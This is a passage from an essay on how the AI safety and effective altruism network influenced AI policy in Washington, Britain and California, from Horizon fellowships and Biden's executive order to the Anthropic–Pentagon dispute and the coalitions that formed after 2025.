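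In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in Congress and several agencies. Critics told Politico that the network would focus legislators on human extinction and on licences that only companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could easily obtain. Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts choose the work, and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation.

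Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still sees a conflict of interest in fellows working on policies that their funder cares about. A donor can have influence without giving orders, because paying for AI experts but not, say, pension experts will affect which subjects an office understands well. But it is hard to find a rule that exists because of a fellow. The newspaper's most suggestive case involves Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow helped write it. Banks had long been a China hawk and would presumably have liked the idea anyway.

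Others had funded government staff before effective altruists did. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discusses an earlier Politico report that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while he was investing heavily in AI.

### Matheny, RAND and the executive order

Jason Matheny connects most of the institutions in the American channel. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which Congress published with his testimony, he worked at Oxford and headed IARPA, which develops technology for the intelligence agencies. He founded CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises the government.

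Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). At the White House, Matheny used a 1970 law on staff exchanges to bring in a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, who became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The newspaper raises a possible conflict of interest, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later defended such limits.

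The documents weaken the charge by showing that the government reimbursed Georgetown monthly for Buchanan's salary. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Anthropic had nothing to sell when the limits began in 2022, and many officials with no interest in AI safety wanted to keep the best chips from China's army. The network probably mattered because it had trained people who could write a workable rule to do that.

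RAND's part in Biden's executive order on AI is a stronger case of influence. The order, signed on 30 October 2023, gave agencies more than 100 tasks. Many concerned discrimination, jobs and privacy, but section 4 dealt with dangerous capabilities. Its central requirement, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, was that companies report to the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, very powerful models that could have both military and civilian uses.

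The drafters tried to define "very powerful" in the text published in the Federal Register (2023). For foreign customers who rent American computers, they set a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than any known model had used. The computers also had to be capable of 10^20 operations a second, a speed that would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Another part of section 4 required agencies that fund biology research to make their researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

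Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped to draft this section. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, followed up in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. He also cited a $16 million payment from Open Philanthropy to RAND for work on AI risk, and said that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson had said that RAND only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

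Cruz's letter is a partisan document, much of it about alleged censorship. The match with the six recommendations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the White House was already working on the order when the RAND official testified. But Matheny told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action" due the following week. He was also an Anthropic trustee until that December, so he held a formal role at an AI company while leading an organisation that helped write the rules for AI companies. Even if he acted in good faith, he should have given up one role before taking on the other.

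Judged by AI safety's own aims, section 4 was the network's largest success in Washington. It lasted less than 15 months because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The British version

Britain moved faster and built something that lasted longer. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei together. The next month he put Ian Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce with £100 million of public money. Hogarth was an investor who had just published an essay urging the world to slow the race to "God-like AI". Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the government early access to their models. In November Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI.

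Politico also published a sceptical account of this network, in which critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from discrimination and other present harms. The Bletchley declaration did mention bias and privacy, though the summit concentrated on the most advanced models.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It survived Sunak's defeat in July 2024, but Biden's order did not survive the Democrats' defeat that November. One reason is that the British state employed the researchers directly, so the new government inherited a working research team. The Labour government also had no reason to treat the institute as its opponents' project, and the AI companies had no reason to fear it, since it could not stop a model's release.

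### The first resistance

The first reported resistance within the American government came from scientists. Biden had placed his own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise NIST's objectivity, and a source said managers had rushed his appointment through without telling staff.

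The report relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks in Biden's order that concerned chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. But he also understood the scientists' unease, because NIST was used to careful measurement and nobody yet knew how to measure hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

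The Commerce Department appointed Christiano as head of AI safety that April, and he gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official defence that the new leaders were "the best in their fields". That was easy to defend on technical grounds in Christiano's case. His association with effective altruism did not prevent his appointment, but it apparently lost the institute some good will among the colleagues it most needed.

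Republicans in Congress questioned the funding. In July 2024 Cruz asked four agencies which of their AI staff were paid by outsiders, Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024) reported. His press release, Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, identified a real gap in the law, which did not require agencies to report these exchanges to the government's personnel office. It also grouped Moskovitz's fellows under "Big Tech", as if a foundation that wanted stricter rules shared an agenda with companies that wanted looser ones.

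Later that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the British Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists GovAI's lobbying, a conference it had co-hosted and the comments it had submitted. In one of those comments, GovAI recommended that NIST draw on a British government paper about frontier AI. NIST had invited comments from the public.

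### California's SB 1047

In California, the companies and the safety advocates ended up on opposite sides of a bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and protect staff who reported dangers. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

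Altman had called for AI licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed this much milder bill, as did Google, Meta and Andreessen's venture firm. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

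Opponents described the bill as the work of doomsayers with effective altruist money. They also criticised the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, for co-founding a company that might sell safety checks to the firms the bill covered. Hendrycks gave up his stake. But Newsom had enough reason to veto the bill without these criticisms, because several of California's largest companies and some prominent Democrats in Congress disliked it. Google and Meta would have resisted liability for catastrophes no matter who had proposed it.

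A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which had many of the same backers. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The main change from the earlier bill was that SB 53 relied on disclosure and left out the liability that companies had fought hardest.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

The tone in Washington changed at once under Trump. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Biden administration of governing in a "spirit of fear" (Mathews 2025, *Trump's tech and science policy chief*). In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute survived, and some Republicans valued it. MeriTalk quotes Representative Jay Obernolte urging the incoming administration to keep it because it would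 be "very critical" to American success in AI.

David Sacks made the most specific charge against Anthropic when he wrote on X in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that only they can afford to follow. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

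SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, does not fit well with the theory that such rules protect the leading companies. The theory is reasonable in general, and Anthropic could certainly afford a compliance department. But as Amodei pointed out in his reply, the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so few start-ups have to worry about them. If such rules protected the leading companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta should also have welcomed SB 1047, but all three opposed it.

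In November, Sacks widened his attack to what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Open Philanthropy replies that it expects great benefits from AI and that leaders of both parties share its view of the risks. Sacks had his own business interests, and GZERO Media's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* reported that he would stay at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, while he served.

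### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from Andreessen's venture firm and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife. It backs candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a safety bill resembling SB 53.

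Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up a rival network called Public First. Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm in February 2026. The donation was perhaps a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with, but it made Anthropic a political opponent of OpenAI, the company its founders had left. It also made the safety side's campaigning partly dependent on an AI company's money, which gave Sacks better evidence for his earlier charge of self-interest.

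### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most damaging quarrel was over a contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department already used Claude on classified networks. Early in 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on keeping its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026), which openly sides with the company, calls these exceptions "modest ethical guidelines".

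On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military suppliers from working with it, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic sued the Department of War and won. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in a military blogger's post, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). The blogger also warns that few firsthand accounts of the negotiations exist. The ruling did not bring the work back, and by September 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic,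 according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

The quarrel also affected appointments. In the spring the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then replaced him before he had finished the paperwork. The department said only that it had decided on a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Two years earlier, the department had appointed Christiano over reported staff objections.

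Yet the administration could not ignore Anthropic, because the company's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that only about 40 organisations had been allowed to use it, reportedly including the National Security Agency. Horizon's guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, joined White House meetings with the company about how to respond. By May, Trump's team was close to adopting many of the Biden policies it had come into office opposing (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

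Trump signed a new executive order on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets both as a turn towards caution. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the order as proof that accelerationists were still in charge, because the White House had considered but dropped licences for the most powerful models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) also says that the policy concerned cybersecurity and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order.

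The truce with Anthropic ended within about a week, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as in effect a licensing regime that could later extend to other labs. It also reports that the confrontation led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Safety advocates had wanted licences that applied to every developer and depended on testing, but Lutnick had imposed controls on a single company during a feud.

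### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September, after Coxon resigned and several AI leaders called for a slower pace, the administration began to attack effective altruism by name. Scribner reports that the Defense Department's chief technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of technology, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the danger from AI a hoax.

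A second post, on 16 September, paired a picture of Trump with a raised fist with a caption saying that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, an article in a London student newspaper (Mathur, 2026). The next day, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) presented the posts as part of an organised campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

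### How much was business as usual?

It would be easy to conclude that the safety movement's old friendships cost it the American government. Much of what happened has simpler explanations.

Trump's campaign had promised to repeal Biden's order, saying it imposed "radical left-wing ideas". The law firm Perkins Coie thinks this referred to NIST's task of helping companies remove racial and gender bias from their models. That part of the order came from the AI ethics side, so Trump would almost certainly have revoked the order even if RAND had never been involved in section 4.

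Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a fund that had spent heavily in the 2024 elections on behalf of cryptocurrency companies. Andreessen's firm was a major donor to both funds, and the two shared a strategist. The cryptocurrency industry had only regulators to fight, with no equivalent of the AI safety movement opposing it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. EPIC's *Trump signs executive order on ‘national framework’ for AI regulation* (2025) criticised the order. State AI laws cover discrimination and fake images as well as catastrophes, and an industry that wants one weak national rule has reason to oppose them all.

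OpenAI is the best test of whether ties to effective altruism were what angered the administration. It took $30 million from Open Philanthropy and had effective altruists on its board, yet it won the Pentagon's business. By then it had asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, and the Brockmans had given $25 million to a fund that supports Trump. Anthropic had backed state laws, refused the Pentagon's terms and hired several of Biden's AI officials, including Buchanan. These differences explain the two companies' treatment much better than their origins do.

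The old ties had narrower effects. They prompted the reported objections at NIST, which had nothing to do with business, and gave Cruz real payments to investigate. They also let Sacks and the Pentagon point to a small group of billionaires and a convicted fraudster instead of arguing directly with the researchers who were warning about extinction. That probably made it easier for Republican politicians to dismiss the warnings, though the ties didn't give industry its motive or its money.

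The ties also never ended all access to government. Horizon was still recruiting fellows in 2026, and more than 90% of its former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's recruitment notice *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

### New allies

As access to the White House became harder, safety advocates found support among people who had never liked Silicon Valley. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hinton signed, as expected, and so did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who had served in Biden's White House; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI.

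In 1999 Yudkowsky had hoped for rich believers in Silicon Valley and politicians who left AI alone. In March 2026 he and other AI researchers met Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the Senate's best-known critics of billionaires, whom Yudkowsky was trying to persuade. Sanders had already called for a halt to new data centres.

Some of the new coalitions ask for much less than a ban. In September 2026 more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security, according to a Semafor report listed on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News* page. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for stronger rules. When it started in 2023, its co-founder Eric Gastfriend told Semafor, in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that he was paying for it entirely himself. Another new think tank in the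 same article depended on Open Philanthropy's money.

These allies have different fears. Bannon and Sanders both distrust the companies, but they would use the power to restrain them for different ends, so the coalition may be unable to write a bill together. It showed that it could block one in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

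The movement's past is a handicap on the left too. Futrelle (2026) argues in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, written for The Nation, that the movement has much worse faults than the gloom Trump complains of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) says in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Readers who accept these criticisms may support strict limits on AI companies and still want nothing to do with the people who first proposed them.

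Safety advocates and their new allies will deal with a Democratic Congress from January 2027, because Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms. Any AI bill they pass will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.
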